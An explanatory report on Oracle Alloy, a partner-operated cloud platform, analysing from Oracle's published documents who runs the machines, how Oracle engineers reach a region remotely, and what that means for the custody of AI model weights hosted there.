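# Oracle Alloy: what the partner operates, what Oracle keeps, and who could reach AI model weights hosted there

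## What Oracle Alloy is and what the partner runs

Oracle Alloy is a cloud platform that Oracle sells to businesses that want to become cloud providers. The buyer, known as the operator or partner, installs the equipment in its own data centre, puts its own name on the service, and sells computing, storage, databases and AI tools to its own customers. These customers, called end customers, deal with the operator and get their bills from it. Oracle's product page names Nomura Research Institute, a Japanese IT services firm, and Saudi Telecom Company as operators. Oracle owns the technology. It designs the platform, writes the software and licenses it to the operator.

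Oracle also handles some of the day-to-day operations. How much is hard to establish, because Oracle describes its share differently in different documents and much of its contract with partners is not public.

The size of that share matters most to customers who store data that must not be copied, such as the weights of an AI model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Oracle markets Alloy partly on this concern, telling partners in a 2026 flyer that they can keep sensitive data, AI models and cloud operations within local jurisdictions. But keeping weights inside a country does not by itself give a customer custody of them. Weight custody means the practical ability to read, copy or release the weights and to stop others from doing so, which depends on who can access the machines.

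### Regions, realms and the machines beneath them

A region is a complete set of cloud hardware and services in one location, including servers, disks, network equipment, and the software that lets customers rent them. A realm is a group of regions that share accounts only with each other. Oracle's public cloud has its own realms, and each Alloy deployment gets a separate one. In a paper on the security of its cloud, Oracle calls these "dedicated realms" and says that customer data stays at the local sites. The separation also appears in web addresses. For the related product Dedicated Region, the sign-in address is the region's identifier followed by the realm's own domain, according to Oracle's *Dedicated Regions*.

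Inside a realm, each customer has a tenancy, an isolated account with its own users, permissions and resources. A bank and a hospital buying from the same Alloy operator have separate tenancies in one realm, quite possibly on the same racks.

When an engineer at the bank asks for a new server, software called the control plane checks that the engineer has permission, finds capacity and starts the machine. The control plane is separate from the machines that do the bank's actual work. In an e-book on Dedicated Region, Oracle gives starting, stopping and terminating machines as examples of control plane operations, and says that they stay on the customer's premises. For Alloy, Oracle (2025) likewise lists a "local control and data plane" in a paper on deployment models for government buyers. "Local" describes where the software runs, but not whose staff can change it.

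Privileged access is the ability to log in to, or change, the machines beneath customers' accounts. Even the bank's most senior administrator does not have it, because that role controls only the bank's tenancy. An employee of the operator who writes price lists does not need it. Someone must have it to repair servers and update software, and that person is in a far better position to reach a customer's files than anyone in another tenancy.

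### The 2022 launch, and how Alloy differs from its siblings

Oracle announced Alloy on 18 October 2022 at its CloudWorld conference. In the launch release, Oracle (2022) offered partners the same infrastructure and platform services that it sold in its public cloud, more than 100 in all, to run in their own data centres. Partners could also build their own services with Oracle's development tools and bring in their own hardware, including mainframes. Oracle aimed Alloy at industries and governments that the public cloud served badly, usually because regulators wanted the work done in the country and under local control. At launch the product was in "limited availability", according to an Oracle blog post. The catalogue has since grown to more than 150 services in Oracle's 2025 paper for governments and more than 200 in the current documentation, which Oracle (2026) publishes under the name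 Oracle Dedicated Cloud.

Readers most easily confuse Alloy with Dedicated Region, which also puts a full Oracle region in somebody else's data centre, on much the same hardware. According to Oracle's overview of Alloy, both products start with three racks and add more for capacity and networking as use grows. They differ in who may use the region and who sells it. One organisation buys a Dedicated Region for its own workloads. It can divide the region into several tenancies, for departments or government agencies, but according to the 2025 paper a government cannot resell the services. An Alloy operator buys a region to resell its services to unrelated customers.

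Who runs the machines is clearer in a Dedicated Region. Oracle "installs, operates, patches, monitors, and maintains" the environment, according to its *Dedicated Region Overview*.

| | Oracle's public cloud | Dedicated Region | Alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any customer | One organisation | Many customers of the operator |
| Who supplies the building | Oracle | The organisation | The operator |
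| Who sets customers' prices | Oracle | Oracle | The operator |
| Who answers a support request first | Oracle | Oracle | The operator |
| Who runs the machines | Oracle | Oracle | Oracle's own accounts conflict |

According to the 2025 paper, both Dedicated Region and Alloy require a contract of at least five years, with a spending commitment for each year and pay-as-you-go rates above it. An Alloy operator therefore commits to spending before it knows how many customers it will have. A Dedicated Region buyer does not face this risk in the same way, because it fills the region with its own work.

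### The building

Under Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Build Readiness*, a planning guide that covers both Alloy and Dedicated Region, the operator is responsible for the site's space, power, cooling, physical security, access for telecoms carriers and daily running. The operator also pays for these, and Oracle has to approve the site.

Oracle's *Site Readiness Overview* shows some of what this involves. The hall needs two separate power paths, backed by batteries and a generator, and air at 18 to 27 degrees Celsius. Doors and delivery routes must accommodate racks weighing up to 900 or 1,150 kilograms. Oracle asks for three layers of physical protection, dual authentication at entry, and cameras that record at least five frames a second, with footage kept for 90 days. Carriers bring their cables in through two "meet-me rooms", and 48 strands of fibre run from there along each of two paths to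 Oracle's equipment. The operator keeps staff on call at all hours. It gives four weeks' notice of planned work that reduces redundancy and two weeks' notice of unscheduled critical maintenance.

These duties let the operator control the building's entrance and use cameras and logs to see who came through it. That control is limited, because Oracle's guide refers to "Oracle-occupied space" within the building, with controlled access into it. The arrangement is clearer for Dedicated Region, where, according to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Security*, only Oracle does hardware maintenance, firmware updates and other work inside a caged area. An Alloy operator may have more latitude, since the 2025 paper allows for partner-managed hardware in Alloy and mentions no such option for Dedicated Region. The full building requirements are in a document that Oracle gives to buyers before they sign.

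The other limit is that guards on site can't see who connects over the network. Oracle states in its architecture documentation, which explicitly covers Alloy, that every region must have an internet connection through which Oracle manages it remotely.

### The business on top

Oracle's description of Alloy's commercial side has hardly changed since 2022. Oracle says the operator decides what to sell, to whom, at what price and under what name.

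An Alloy operator can put its own brand where public cloud customers would see Oracle's. A 2023 Oracle post on the operator's tools describes a single screen where staff choose the logo and colours, which then appear in the customers' console, service status pages, sign-up process, automatic emails, announcements and documentation. The operator can also write its own terms of use.

The operator puts together packages, sets up price lists and discount schedules, and can give a single subscription its own rate card, a table of what each service costs that customer. In a post from about May 2025, Oracle announced support for several currencies, and for several price lists in one currency, so that an operator could charge small firms and ministries differently. The operator also sets quotas, which limit how much of each resource a customer may use. It monitors how full the region is, forecasts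 demand, and orders more equipment from Oracle when space runs short.

The partner's staff do this work in the operator console, a separate website from the one customers use. Oracle confirmed in an accessibility report of January 2024 that Alloy operators use it. The most detailed public account of the console is in Oracle's identity and access manual for a different product, *Dedicated Region*. That manual is written for organisations that host several tenancies and need some of the same tools, so Alloy's version may differ in details. It divides the operator's staff into groups. Order managers create orders and check whether customers have activated their accounts. Subscription managers can suspend or reinstate subscriptions, billing managers run the billing and can place a customer on hold, and limits managers change quotas. Members of one group cannot open another group's tools.

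According to that manual, Oracle sets up the environment and then transfers control, after which it "no longer has console access". The operator can also delete Oracle employees' remaining accounts from the tenancy that holds the operator's own resources. But Oracle's engineers still run the machines around the clock, using time-limited logins through a guarded gateway server, according to Oracle's security documentation for Dedicated Region. Sole control of the console therefore shows that an Alloy operator runs the business, but not that Oracle has lost privileged access to the servers.

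The commercial tools are also Oracle software. Pricing, subscriptions and billing run on Oracle Fusion, its suite of business applications, though the operator decides what goes on the invoice. The operator gets four dashboards, covering revenue, consumption, orders and support requests, which draw on Horizon, described by Oracle as its internal data and analytics platform. Operators can connect their existing billing and support systems, as Oracle advertised at the launch and still does, which makes them slightly less dependent on Oracle's tools. Oracle's 2023 post does not say where Horizon keeps the data, which leaves open whether Oracle can see an operator's customer list or sales figures through these tools.

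### Reserved Regions

Oracle has since added the Alloy Reserved Region for customers who do not want to share a region. It is an extra region within the operator's existing realm that only one named end customer can see or use. It has its own compute, storage and network equipment, according to Oracle's product page, and a realm can contain several. The customer can link its Reserved Region to the operator's main regions, so a copy of its systems there can take over after a failure.

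The region can also be in the end customer's own data centre, as Oracle explained when it announced the option. A bank hosting a Reserved Region this way would presumably control physical access, which is otherwise the operator's job, though Oracle does not specify in its descriptions whether the bank or the operator would then handle the facility duties.

Hosting model weights in a Reserved Region removes the risk that another customer on the same hardware breaks the isolation between tenancies, but not the risk from administrators. Oracle says the operator manages a Reserved Region with the same tools, governance processes and operational model as its other regions, so whoever holds privileged access in the main regions very likely holds it in the Reserved Region too.

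### A bank's subscription, from order to first ticket

As a hypothetical example, a bank wants to run a fraud-detection model in a telecoms company's Alloy region. Oracle has published some of the steps for Alloy itself and others only for Dedicated Region's use of the operator console.

The telecoms company already has a price list in the local currency. The bank negotiates a discount, and the company's staff write a rate card for this subscription. On the Dedicated Region pattern, a subscription manager then receives the quote, fills in a request form and places the order. In Alloy, the order goes through a Fusion screen, where the staff member picks the currency. The subscription combines a period of service, a billing model and the rate card.

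The bank receives an activation email, which an order manager can resend if it gets lost. Activating the account gives the bank a tenancy. The bank's administrator adds colleagues and sets their permissions, and its engineers sign in to a console with the telecoms company's logo on it. They can then create and delete servers without asking anyone, and they upload the fraud model's weights like any other file.

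After a few weeks, the bank requests more graphics processors than its quota allows. According to the Dedicated Region manual, a limits manager can ask the customer for more detail, decline the request, or escalate it to Oracle for approval. To raise a limit, the manager enters the new quantity, and the console converts it into an equivalent sum of money before the change takes effect. Even with a higher quota, the telecoms company must order more processors from Oracle if the region has none to spare.

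The telecoms company chooses the billing schedule. On the billing date, a billing manager starts the run, and the bank receives an invoice from the telecoms company. According to Oracle's 2025 post, if the subscription expires without being renewed, the bank keeps its service under an open-ended pay-as-you-go arrangement, which the operator can convert back into a commitment.

So far the bank has had no dealings with Oracle, and Oracle's staff have had very little to do. Then the bank's database stops responding, and the bank opens a ticket with the telecoms company. The company's support staff check for ordinary causes, such as a wrong setting, a full disk or a withdrawn permission. The ticket appears on the support dashboard, where managers can filter by severity, status and channel. If the fault lies deeper, the company turns to Oracle, whose teams handle service troubleshooting, outages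 and escalations, according to the Alloy product page.

A bank with its own Dedicated Region would go straight to Oracle for support. Oracle's *Customer Support* page for that product sets a target of 15 minutes for responding to a critical outage. As an Alloy customer, the bank instead gets the service level in the telecoms company's own terms, and any commitment Oracle has made to the telecoms company is between those two companies. The support ticket is also the first point in this example at which someone may need to log in to the machines under the bank's tenancy. The order, rate card and invoice don't determine whether that person works for the telecoms company or for Oracle.

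### Two meanings of "operate"

Oracle and its partners use the word "operate" for two kinds of work. Running the business means selling subscriptions, setting prices and quotas, sending invoices, answering calls, and looking after the building. Running the machines means monitoring servers, installing updates, replacing faulty parts, and logging in when something breaks. A company can do all of the business work without being able to log in to any server.

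The meaning of "operate" varies even within one product. In the launch release, an executive of Nomura Research Institute, the first Dedicated Region customer, describes the platform under two of the firm's financial applications as provided by Oracle and operated by Nomura Research Institute. According to Oracle's overview, Oracle operates every Dedicated Region. Both can be true if the executive meant the applications and the accounts on top, and Oracle meant the hardware and services beneath.

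For Alloy, the two meanings do not reconcile the texts so easily. In 2022 Oracle offered partners "full control of operations", and the details it gave go beyond the business sense. The launch release lists the data centre's location, how the partner staffs it and who may enter, along with the right to stay on particular software versions and to decide when updates happen. In a blog post the same month, Oracle said that partners can use their own staff for operations and "control patching, upgrades, and rollbacks", which is work done on the machines. In the trade press, Channel Futures' *Oracle Cloud’s New Alloy Platform* also took the promise in its strong sense, reporting that partners would "manage all the operations".

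The 2026 documentation divides the work differently. The Alloy overview describes an "Oracle-managed cloud foundation" combined with a layer that the partner manages for the business and the customer experience. Oracle supplies "secure service operations" and looks after the product over its lifetime, while the partner provides the hosting environment and runs the customer-facing business. The site planning guide, which expressly applies to Alloy, says more directly that Oracle "delivers and operates the cloud platform" inside the building that the partner has prepared. Taken literally, this means that Oracle, not the partner, operates the machines.

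Oracle's 2026 sales documents conflict with technical documentation it publishes in the same year. In a 2026 brochure, Oracle still tells prospective partners that they can retain "full operational control", and in its 2026 flyer it promises operational, administrative and commercial control together. This marketing does not fit the explanation that Oracle changed the product between 2022 and 2026.

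Other texts fall in between. According to the undated product page, the operator's staff can carry out standard tasks such as basic patching and service updates on their own, while Oracle handles nonstandard upgrades and outages. The 2025 paper for governments lists network operations as Oracle's, but describes the cloud hardware and services as "Partner- or Oracle-managed". That "or" suggests the division may vary by contract. If so, the documentation could describe the usual arrangement and the brochures the most that a partner can negotiate. This reading is plausible but unconfirmed, and it fits poorly with the planning guide, which states Oracle's role without an alternative.

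None of these documents binds Oracle to anything. The launch release warns that statements about future plans may not come true, and both the 2025 paper and the 2026 brochure state that they create no contractual obligations. The technical documentation probably deserves more weight than the brochures, because engineers plan real sites from it and an error there would cost Oracle money. But it is Oracle's general description of the product, and a particular partner's region may differ from it. The people with privileged access to the servers that hold a customer's model weights are mainly Oracle's if the documentation is right about a given region, and mainly the partner's if the brochures are right.

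## Oracle's remote administration of the platform

Oracle does not make clear who runs the machines in an Alloy region from day to day, but it is much more specific about the network connection its own engineers use to reach them.

### What counts as administrative access

A remote administrator uses administrative access, also called privileged access, over a network. They may be in another building or another country, with no key to the data centre and no account in any customer's tenancy.

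A technician with physical access to the server can switch it off or pull out a disk, but reading the disk is harder. Oracle (2024) says in its cloud security paper that its block and object storage services encrypt stored data by default, so a stolen disk is of little use without the keys. Oracle also forbids anyone to take storage media that hold customer data out of the data hall. Faulty disks stay in a secure bin there until staff demagnetise and shred them.

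The administrators of a bank that rents servers in the region can read and delete every file in the bank's tenancy, but they cannot see the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual ones.

Someone with full rights on the hypervisor can usually read what the virtual machines running on it are doing. Oracle describes its own staff as having such rights in at least one product, its managed database service. In an overview of Operator Access Control, a tool that restricts its employees' logins, Oracle writes that the service's operators have "complete, unrestrained access to all components", including the hypervisor and the customer's virtual machines. That passage is not about Alloy, and Oracle had a reason to state the problem starkly because it was presenting a tool to address it. In a 2023 blog post about access to its cloud in general, Oracle claims to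 have "no insight into the customer data" stored there. Both statements can be true if Oracle's staff do not look at customer data in their normal work but are technically able to, which is the more important fact for the custody of model weights.

### The Oracle secure area

The owner of a building that houses a Dedicated Region may not be free to enter the caged area that holds the servers. Only Oracle works on the equipment in this cage, which it calls the Oracle secure area. According to Oracle's *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ*, Oracle also handles data destruction and carries out planned audits there. In an older e-book about the same product, Oracle says it installs, monitors and maintains the cage's cameras, two-factor locks and intrusion detectors. A Dedicated Region customer may therefore depend on Oracle for footage from the cameras closest to the racks.

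There is less public evidence about Alloy. Oracle's *Security*, a page of the site guide for Alloy and Dedicated Region, requires auditable access into every "Oracle-occupied area", preferably by badge plus a biometric check. The operator's security staff may have no other duties, must aim to reach an alarm within 15 minutes, and must send a first email about it within 30 minutes of noticing it. They keep visitor logs for at least three months. The wording suggests that an Alloy site has an enclosure much like Dedicated Region's, but the page does not specify whose technicians may enter.

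An operator that cannot open the enclosure can still cut its power and network connections, because both run through the operator's building.

### The five circuits

Oracle's architecture documentation lists five types of network circuit for a region and requires that the necessary ones stay active at all times.

| Circuit | What it is for | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Oracle's management of the region, and the public's access to services in it | Two at 10 Gbps |
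| Inter-region | Traffic between regions | Two at 10 or 100 Gbps |
| FastConnect | Customers' private lines into the region | 1, 10 or 100 Gbps |
| Out-of-band | Emergency access to the region's edge | 1 Gbps |
| Data centre operator access | Internet access for people working on site | At least 100 Mbps |

Oracle manages the region through a mandatory pair of internet circuits. These circuits also carry public traffic, such as visits to a website that a customer hosts in the region. An operator therefore cannot disconnect them to block Oracle's management traffic without also cutting off public access.

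Oracle asks that different providers supply these circuits along different routes, and that its network operations centre, the team that monitors the network around the clock and handles faults, have "management authority" over them. Oracle does not define this term. It could mean only that Oracle's staff may report faults and request changes directly with the telecoms carrier, or it could also let them configure the circuits' equipment.

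The out-of-band circuit lets engineers repair the region's edge routers, which connect it to the outside world, when the normal path fails. For example, a mistake in a router's settings could cut the region off from the internet and leave the engineer unable to reach the router to undo it. The circuit is a separate internet connection with its own addresses, which come from the carrier. It leads to a hardened server, from which an engineer can open a terminal on the edge routers. Access lists limit who may connect to the server. Oracle calls this "break-glass" access and reserves it for last-resort recovery. It doesn't state who holds the login, but it is very probably Oracle, because the routers belong to the platform and Oracle runs the network operations centre.

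In the documented design, the emergency path ends at the edge routers. Oracle doesn't describe it as a way into the servers that hold customers' files, but an engineer who uses it to repair a router reopens the normal way in.

Traffic between regions runs over Oracle's backbone, its private long-distance network. Oracle uses MACsec, a standard that encrypts traffic between two neighbouring devices, on the links it manages. An operator that copies a customer's data to a second region for safety therefore relies on Oracle for both the link and the software at each end.

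A realm's operator can register as a partner in FastConnect, Oracle's private-line service, and carry its customers' lines into the region. The operator's network then sits between a customer, such as a bank, and that customer's servers. A customer that does not want to trust that network can run an encrypted tunnel inside the line.

The smallest circuit gives on-site staff an ordinary internet connection, preferably over Wi-Fi. They must keep any device tethered to it separate from the region's network.

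### What the partner's firewall may block

Oracle allows a region to connect to the internet in two ways. The region's gateways can exchange traffic directly with internet providers, or the operator can supply the connection, with all traffic passing through its own equipment first. Only the second option lets the operator put a firewall across the whole region.

An operator that chooses it gains real powers. It can refuse traffic from particular networks, close particular ports and apply the same rules to every customer. It can buy the firewall from any vendor and arrange it as it likes, provided Oracle is satisfied that the connection is resilient. It needs at least two devices and two circuits, and it takes over responsibility for keeping the region on the internet. (That last duty is hard to reconcile with a wide reading of Oracle's "management authority" over the circuits, which may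 mainly concern the direct arrangement.)

The operator's powers do not extend to Oracle's own management traffic, which Oracle states "must always pass without restriction". Oracle sends the operator an allowlist policy that identifies the traffic the firewall must let through. When Oracle announces a change to the list, the operator must apply it within 72 hours. The operator also may not translate the region's public addresses into others, a common practice on company networks. Oracle assigns those addresses and expects to reach the region at them.

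The operator must enter the change within 72 hours, and Oracle's public documentation includes no step for the operator to review a new entry and reject it. If Oracle began managing the region from a new office abroad and added that office's addresses, the operator would have three days to allow them.

Oracle gives more detail for Dedicated Region, where it says a customer may permit or deny any address, port or protocol outside the allowlist, as long as the customer doesn't alter or block Oracle's traffic. Oracle announces changes to the allowlist through the cloud's own notice system, and the customer opens a support request before any network maintenance that could interrupt the connection. These instructions refer to the shared architecture documentation for the main rules, so Alloy's are probably similar.

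An operator could record Oracle's traffic without blocking it. The logs would show when someone connected, from which addresses and how much data moved, but not what the engineer typed. Oracle's staff connect through encrypted channels, and decrypting the traffic in transit would count as altering it.

The volume of outbound traffic could still reveal that someone is copying model weights. A one-terabyte file takes at least 13 minutes to send over one 10 Gbps circuit, and traffic on that scale might stand out, though less so if the transfer were spread over a month. Oracle's monitoring presumably sends data out of the region anyway, so the operator would first have to learn how much traffic is normal in a week.

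### How an Oracle engineer logs in

Oracle's security documentation for Dedicated Region describes Oracle's login procedure more fully than its other published material. Combined with Oracle's general descriptions of its cloud, it gives a fairly complete sequence of steps.

The engineer first needs an authorised role in Oracle's corporate identity system. Oracle periodically reviews the lists of authorised staff and removes people who no longer need access. The engineer then connects from a device that Oracle manages, which must meet Oracle's security requirements.

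The next step is a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection into Oracle's production network. Oracle says this step is compulsory and requires both a password and a hardware key, a small physical token. A stolen or guessed password is therefore not enough to get in.

The VPN leads to the region's gateway server, which Oracle calls a bastion. In a Dedicated Region, the bastion accepts connections only from approved origins and requires a hardware key again. The session expires after a set time, and the engineer can reach only the servers needed for the task. From the bastion, the engineer uses SSH, a standard tool for running commands on a remote computer over an encrypted connection.

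Oracle logs all administrative access, and automated systems monitor the logs. The public descriptions do not give the length of a session.

These controls protect well against an outsider with a stolen password, and they discourage employees from looking around without a reason. They do much less against a decision by Oracle itself, because Oracle authorises the engineer, supplies the device, sets the session's length and keeps the logs. In its Dedicated Region documentation, Oracle tells customers to include its procedures in their own reviews of access and changes. In regions with several tenancies, it gives the operator a security dashboard showing tickets for issues, including tickets that Oracle's security team opened for the operator. Oracle does not mention giving the operator a record of the commands its engineers ran.

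### Where the engineer arrives

Oracle divides a region's internal network into segments it calls enclaves. The core service enclave holds the software that runs the cloud, including the services for identity, storage, encryption keys and physical server management. Customers' virtual machines and networks are in the overlay enclave. A separate network connects the management controllers built into the servers and accepts commands only from the core service enclave.

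Oracle's staff enter the core only with explicit permission from an authorised person. Software in the core can restart a physical server and wipe and reinstall its firmware, the low-level code that runs before the operating system.

Oracle says narrow access lists limit what can pass from customers' machines to the core. This guards against a customer who breaks out of a virtual machine and tries to take over the cloud's own services. For movement from the core to customers' machines, Oracle says only that it tightly controls communication between segments. This doesn't resolve the main concern about weights, which is that someone in the core could move from there to the customer's machines.

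### Whether the login rules hold for Alloy

No public document describes the login procedure for an Alloy region specifically, but there is fairly good indirect evidence that it is the same.

The strongest evidence that Oracle's standard access controls apply to Alloy is a 2023 post on access management. In it, Oracle states that it implements the same access controls "across all OCI deployment models", where OCI is Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the cloud on which Alloy runs. The post doesn't mention Alloy, but Oracle had announced it the year before, so the phrase should include it. In its 2024 security paper, which does name Alloy, Oracle writes that it builds these dedicated realms with the same security-first principles as the rest of its cloud. That is vaguer than saying it follows the same procedures, and Oracle's disclaimer tells readers not to rely on the paper when they buy.

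Oracle also has an economic reason to use a common login procedure for all partners. In a 2023 post about Alloy's progress, it says it builds its services with standardised tools and processes so that they can run in any region. A separate login procedure for each partner would make that standardisation harder.

All of this concerns Oracle's employees. If a partner's staff also have privileged access, Oracle has published nothing that shows whether they use the same bastions and hardware keys or appear in the same logs. A customer would want to know, because the partner's staff might work in the same building as the customer's competitors.

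Oracle also hasn't published where its Alloy engineers are. In another 2023 post, on the people behind its cloud, Oracle explains that a global team looks after its commercial public regions and Dedicated Regions, while other offerings have stricter arrangements. In its EU Sovereign Cloud, for example, staff must live in the EU and work for separate Oracle companies there. The post doesn't mention Alloy's staffing. A reasonable guess is that the global team looks after Alloy too, since it closely resembles Dedicated Region, but a partner with a strict regulator may have negotiated something else.

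### "Partner- or Oracle-managed"

The strongest sign that the division of work can vary is in Oracle's 2025 paper for government buyers, which describes Alloy's hardware and services as "Partner- or Oracle-managed". Oracle keeps network operations for itself. For Dedicated Region, the paper lists hardware, networking and services as Oracle-managed.

Oracle split a single line about Dedicated Region into two for Alloy and put networking on the side that Oracle keeps, which makes a careless choice of words less likely. The split is also consistent with the architecture documentation, in which Oracle's network operations centre has authority over the internet circuits and its management traffic always gets through.

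If both descriptions are right, even the most independent Alloy operator still has Oracle running its network. The operator's staff might log in to servers, replace parts and restart services, while Oracle's engineers manage the routers and switches that connect the servers. Oracle would then decide which machines can connect to each other, and its own servers and bastions depend on those decisions. Managing the network would not in itself give Oracle access to the contents of a server's disk or memory.

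Other Oracle texts support some operational role for the partner but don't show how extensive it is. Oracle's *ACR* (2023), the accessibility report on the operator console, mentions that Alloy operators can take on "region support and operational responsibilities". In the documentation for OCC, a tool for monitoring and planning capacity, Oracle restricts the monitoring of metrics to a realm's owner or operator. Oracle's *Getting Started with OCC* notes that in dedicated cloud realms the owner or operator "may be different" from Oracle. An operator may then be able to monitor its own region's health, but that is far more limited than having administrative rights to the machines.

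Oracle's launch announcement specified provider training only in first-line technical and account support. It also offered more generally to train and certify providers to "run, manage, and operate" Alloy, which sounds like work on the machines. Oracle kept the "deep service operations issues" for itself, and a team that handles those issues needs some way to reach the machines.

### Isolated Region, which has no link to Oracle

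Unlike Alloy, which requires an internet connection, Oracle Cloud Isolated Region is "air-gapped", meaning it has none. Oracle designed it for classified work by governments and armed forces, and now also markets it to private organisations with strict rules.

Nobody can log in to an Isolated Region from abroad, so the people who run it have to be nearby. According to the 2023 post on personnel, Oracle staffs each region with a team that serves only one customer. The team's members are citizens of the customer's country, live there, and may need whatever security clearance the customer sets. The customer can also supply its own staff, in any role, for joint operations.

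In newer descriptions of the Isolated Region, Oracle lets the customer or a partner run it instead of Oracle. A product page offers both operating models, and a datasheet for defence buyers describes a region that the customer's own personnel or a trusted partner operate, in a space as small as about 12 square metres. The region still has a full range of services, and another page lists the latest graphics processors and generative AI services among them.

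Oracle can deliver a full region that runs disconnected, and it can let another organization operate that region. Alloy's mandatory link to Oracle is therefore mostly a choice about how to run the service. The link probably keeps costs down, because one remote team can look after many regions and fix a fault in all of them at once, while a security-cleared local team on duty day and night at a single site is expensive.

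The comparison also shows that Oracle can be specific when it means to hand over control. For Isolated Region, it sets out requirements for citizenship, residence, clearances and joint staffing. For Alloy, it promises partners full control but does not say who may log in, and its architecture documentation requires a permanent access route for Oracle staff.

### Blocking Oracle for a week

Suppose an Alloy operator decides to keep Oracle's engineers out for seven days, perhaps during a dispute or while a customer trains a model it considers especially sensitive.

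If the region's gateways exchange traffic directly with internet providers, the operator has no firewall of its own with which to block Oracle. It could disconnect the internet circuits in its building, but that would cut off every internet-facing service in the region, leaving only customers with private lines connected. The experiment therefore suits an operator that supplies the internet connection itself. That operator can block Oracle quite precisely because the allowlist identifies the traffic to stop.

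The operator breaks Oracle's requirements as soon as the rule takes effect. The 72-hour period applies to changes in the allowlist and doesn't permit the operator to block traffic already on it.

For customers, the first day would probably look normal. A realm has its own control plane and its own data plane, the part that does customers' work, according to Oracle's post on realms (2023), and Oracle describes both as local in an Alloy region. The 2024 security paper places the identity and encryption key services inside the region too. Oracle also writes that it designs each region to operate independently, "in a 'self-contained' manner". So the bank's servers should keep running, and its engineers should still be able to sign in, start new machines and open their files.

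Some functions might fail early, though. Oracle doesn't disclose whether any component needs to contact Oracle regularly, for example to check a licence or renew a certificate. The operator's business dashboards could also stop updating if Horizon, the Oracle platform behind them, is outside the region.

Meanwhile Oracle would lose its ability to monitor the region and its usual remote access. It would still have the out-of-band circuit, which, as far as the published design shows, does not pass through the operator's firewall. An Oracle engineer could use it to inspect the edge routers and conclude that the fault lay beyond them, but couldn't use it to change the operator's firewall. It is unknown whether Oracle could improvise another management route through the emergency server. The operator could also disconnect the circuit inside the building. Oracle would then have to send people,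 and the operator's guards could refuse them entry.

If Oracle manages the hardware, a component that has failed by the middle of the week would stay broken, and the region would rely on its spare capacity. If the partner manages it, its technicians may be able to replace the part, but they would have to phone Oracle about anything unusual. Software would fall behind in both cases. Oracle promises thousands of updates a month, so the region would miss at least several hundred in seven days, assuming they come over the blocked connection. Some would be security fixes, so an operator that blocked Oracle to protect its customers would leave known vulnerabilities that others could exploit.

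On the eighth day the operator removes the rule, and Oracle's access returns as it was.

During the week, the block stopped Oracle engineers from logging in through the normal route. It did not restrict the Oracle software already running in the region, which kept its full rights over the machines, and anyone on the operator's side with privileged access kept that too. A bank worried about its weights could only ask the operator to impose the block, and the operator would be risking its relationship with its sole supplier. In a Reserved Region inside the bank's own data centre, the bank might conceivably run the firewall itself, since Oracle's architecture documentation allows "a customer or operator" to supply the internet connection. Oracle does not explain how that wording applies when the customer and the operator are separate companies.

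### What the unpublished document could settle

What an operator could do in practice depends partly on the Dedicated Cloud Build Requirements Document, the pre-contract document that contains the full building requirements. Oracle says it also covers project-specific obligations and customer responsibilities.

It is the most likely place to find out whether the rule on management traffic has exceptions, such as for a scheduled blackout or an emergency, and what happens to an operator that misses the 72-hour deadline. It may also define the "management authority" over the internet circuits and specify who holds the login for the out-of-band server and who may enter the space Oracle occupies.

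The document is a specification for building a cloud, so it probably won't show whose staff log in to the servers or from which country. Those operating terms are more likely to be in each partner's contract with Oracle. Two Alloy regions built to the same specification could therefore have different people administering them.

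## Who fixes faults and who installs updates

Engineers usually need access to the machines beneath customers' accounts to fix faults or change software. In an Alloy region, Oracle and the operator share both kinds of work, and how they divide it largely determines how often Oracle's staff have a reason to log in.

### Operations and support

In its 2023 post about personnel, Oracle distinguishes cloud operations from cloud support. Operations staff work continuously, monitoring performance, keeping logs and installing patches without waiting for requests. When a customer reports a problem, support staff judge how serious it is, then solve it or pass it on.

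Oracle gives its Security Operations team as an example of an operations group. The team protects the machines that host customers' systems and the virtual networks between them. It also watches for new internet threats and works with Oracle's engineers to close weaknesses. It follows documented procedures and records its actions in a secure ticketing system. A team like this can make changes to a region even if no customer has reported a problem.

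That post doesn't cover Alloy. The nearest equivalent is the Alloy product page, where Oracle says operators can handle standard tasks "such as basic patching and service updates" and leave troubleshooting, nonstandard upgrades, outages and escalations to Oracle's own teams.

Much then depends on what counts as "basic", "standard" and "nonstandard", which Oracle doesn't define publicly. Oracle probably decides whether a particular patch is basic, because it wrote the patch and knows what it might break. The word "can" also leaves room for an operator to let Oracle do all the patching.

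The operator's staff might do basic patching without logging in to servers, by approving updates in a console and leaving Oracle's software to install them. They might instead have full administrative rights and install updates by hand. Only the second arrangement would give them the access needed to read a customer's model weights.

### A fault, from the customer to Oracle's engineers

Suppose a bank runs an AI model in an Alloy region and its servers cannot load the model's weights from storage. The cause determines how far the bank's support ticket is escalated.

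If a bank employee removes a permission by mistake, the operator's support staff can find the error and explain how to restore it. Nobody has to work on the machines that run the bank's tenancy.

The storage service might instead have a known defect for which Oracle has already released a patch. Under the division of work on Oracle's product page, the operator's staff would install the patch if it counts as basic. But Oracle states in its site planning guide that it operates the platform itself, in which case its own staff would install the patch.

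If nobody has seen the defect before, the operator must ask Oracle for help. Oracle describes the next steps only for Dedicated Region, where two tiers of support staff handle requests and pass the difficult ones to a third tier, the engineers responsible for the service. An Alloy operator presumably replaces at least the first tier. Oracle hasn't said publicly whether the operator's request then goes through the second tier or straight to the engineers. The engineers may diagnose the fault from monitoring data, but if they can't, someone with privileged access has to examine the storage servers.

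Oracle's severity levels for Dedicated Region affect how long this takes. The highest level covers data corruption, the loss of a critical function, and security incidents that might expose data. Only these problems get Oracle's 15-minute response target, and Oracle then works with the customer until they are resolved. Lower levels get only best effort, even when important features are unavailable and the customer can work only in a restricted way. The bank might regard its broken model as critical, but the operator files the request with Oracle, so the bank's view counts only if the operator agrees.

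A support request can also carry information out of the region. Dedicated Region customers file theirs through My Oracle Support, Oracle's general support site, and Oracle advises them to decide in advance what data their staff may upload. Oracle doesn't specify whether an Alloy operator uses the same site for its own requests. Some other Oracle products, including its EU Sovereign Cloud, have separate ticketing systems within their own realms, so the technology to keep tickets local exists.

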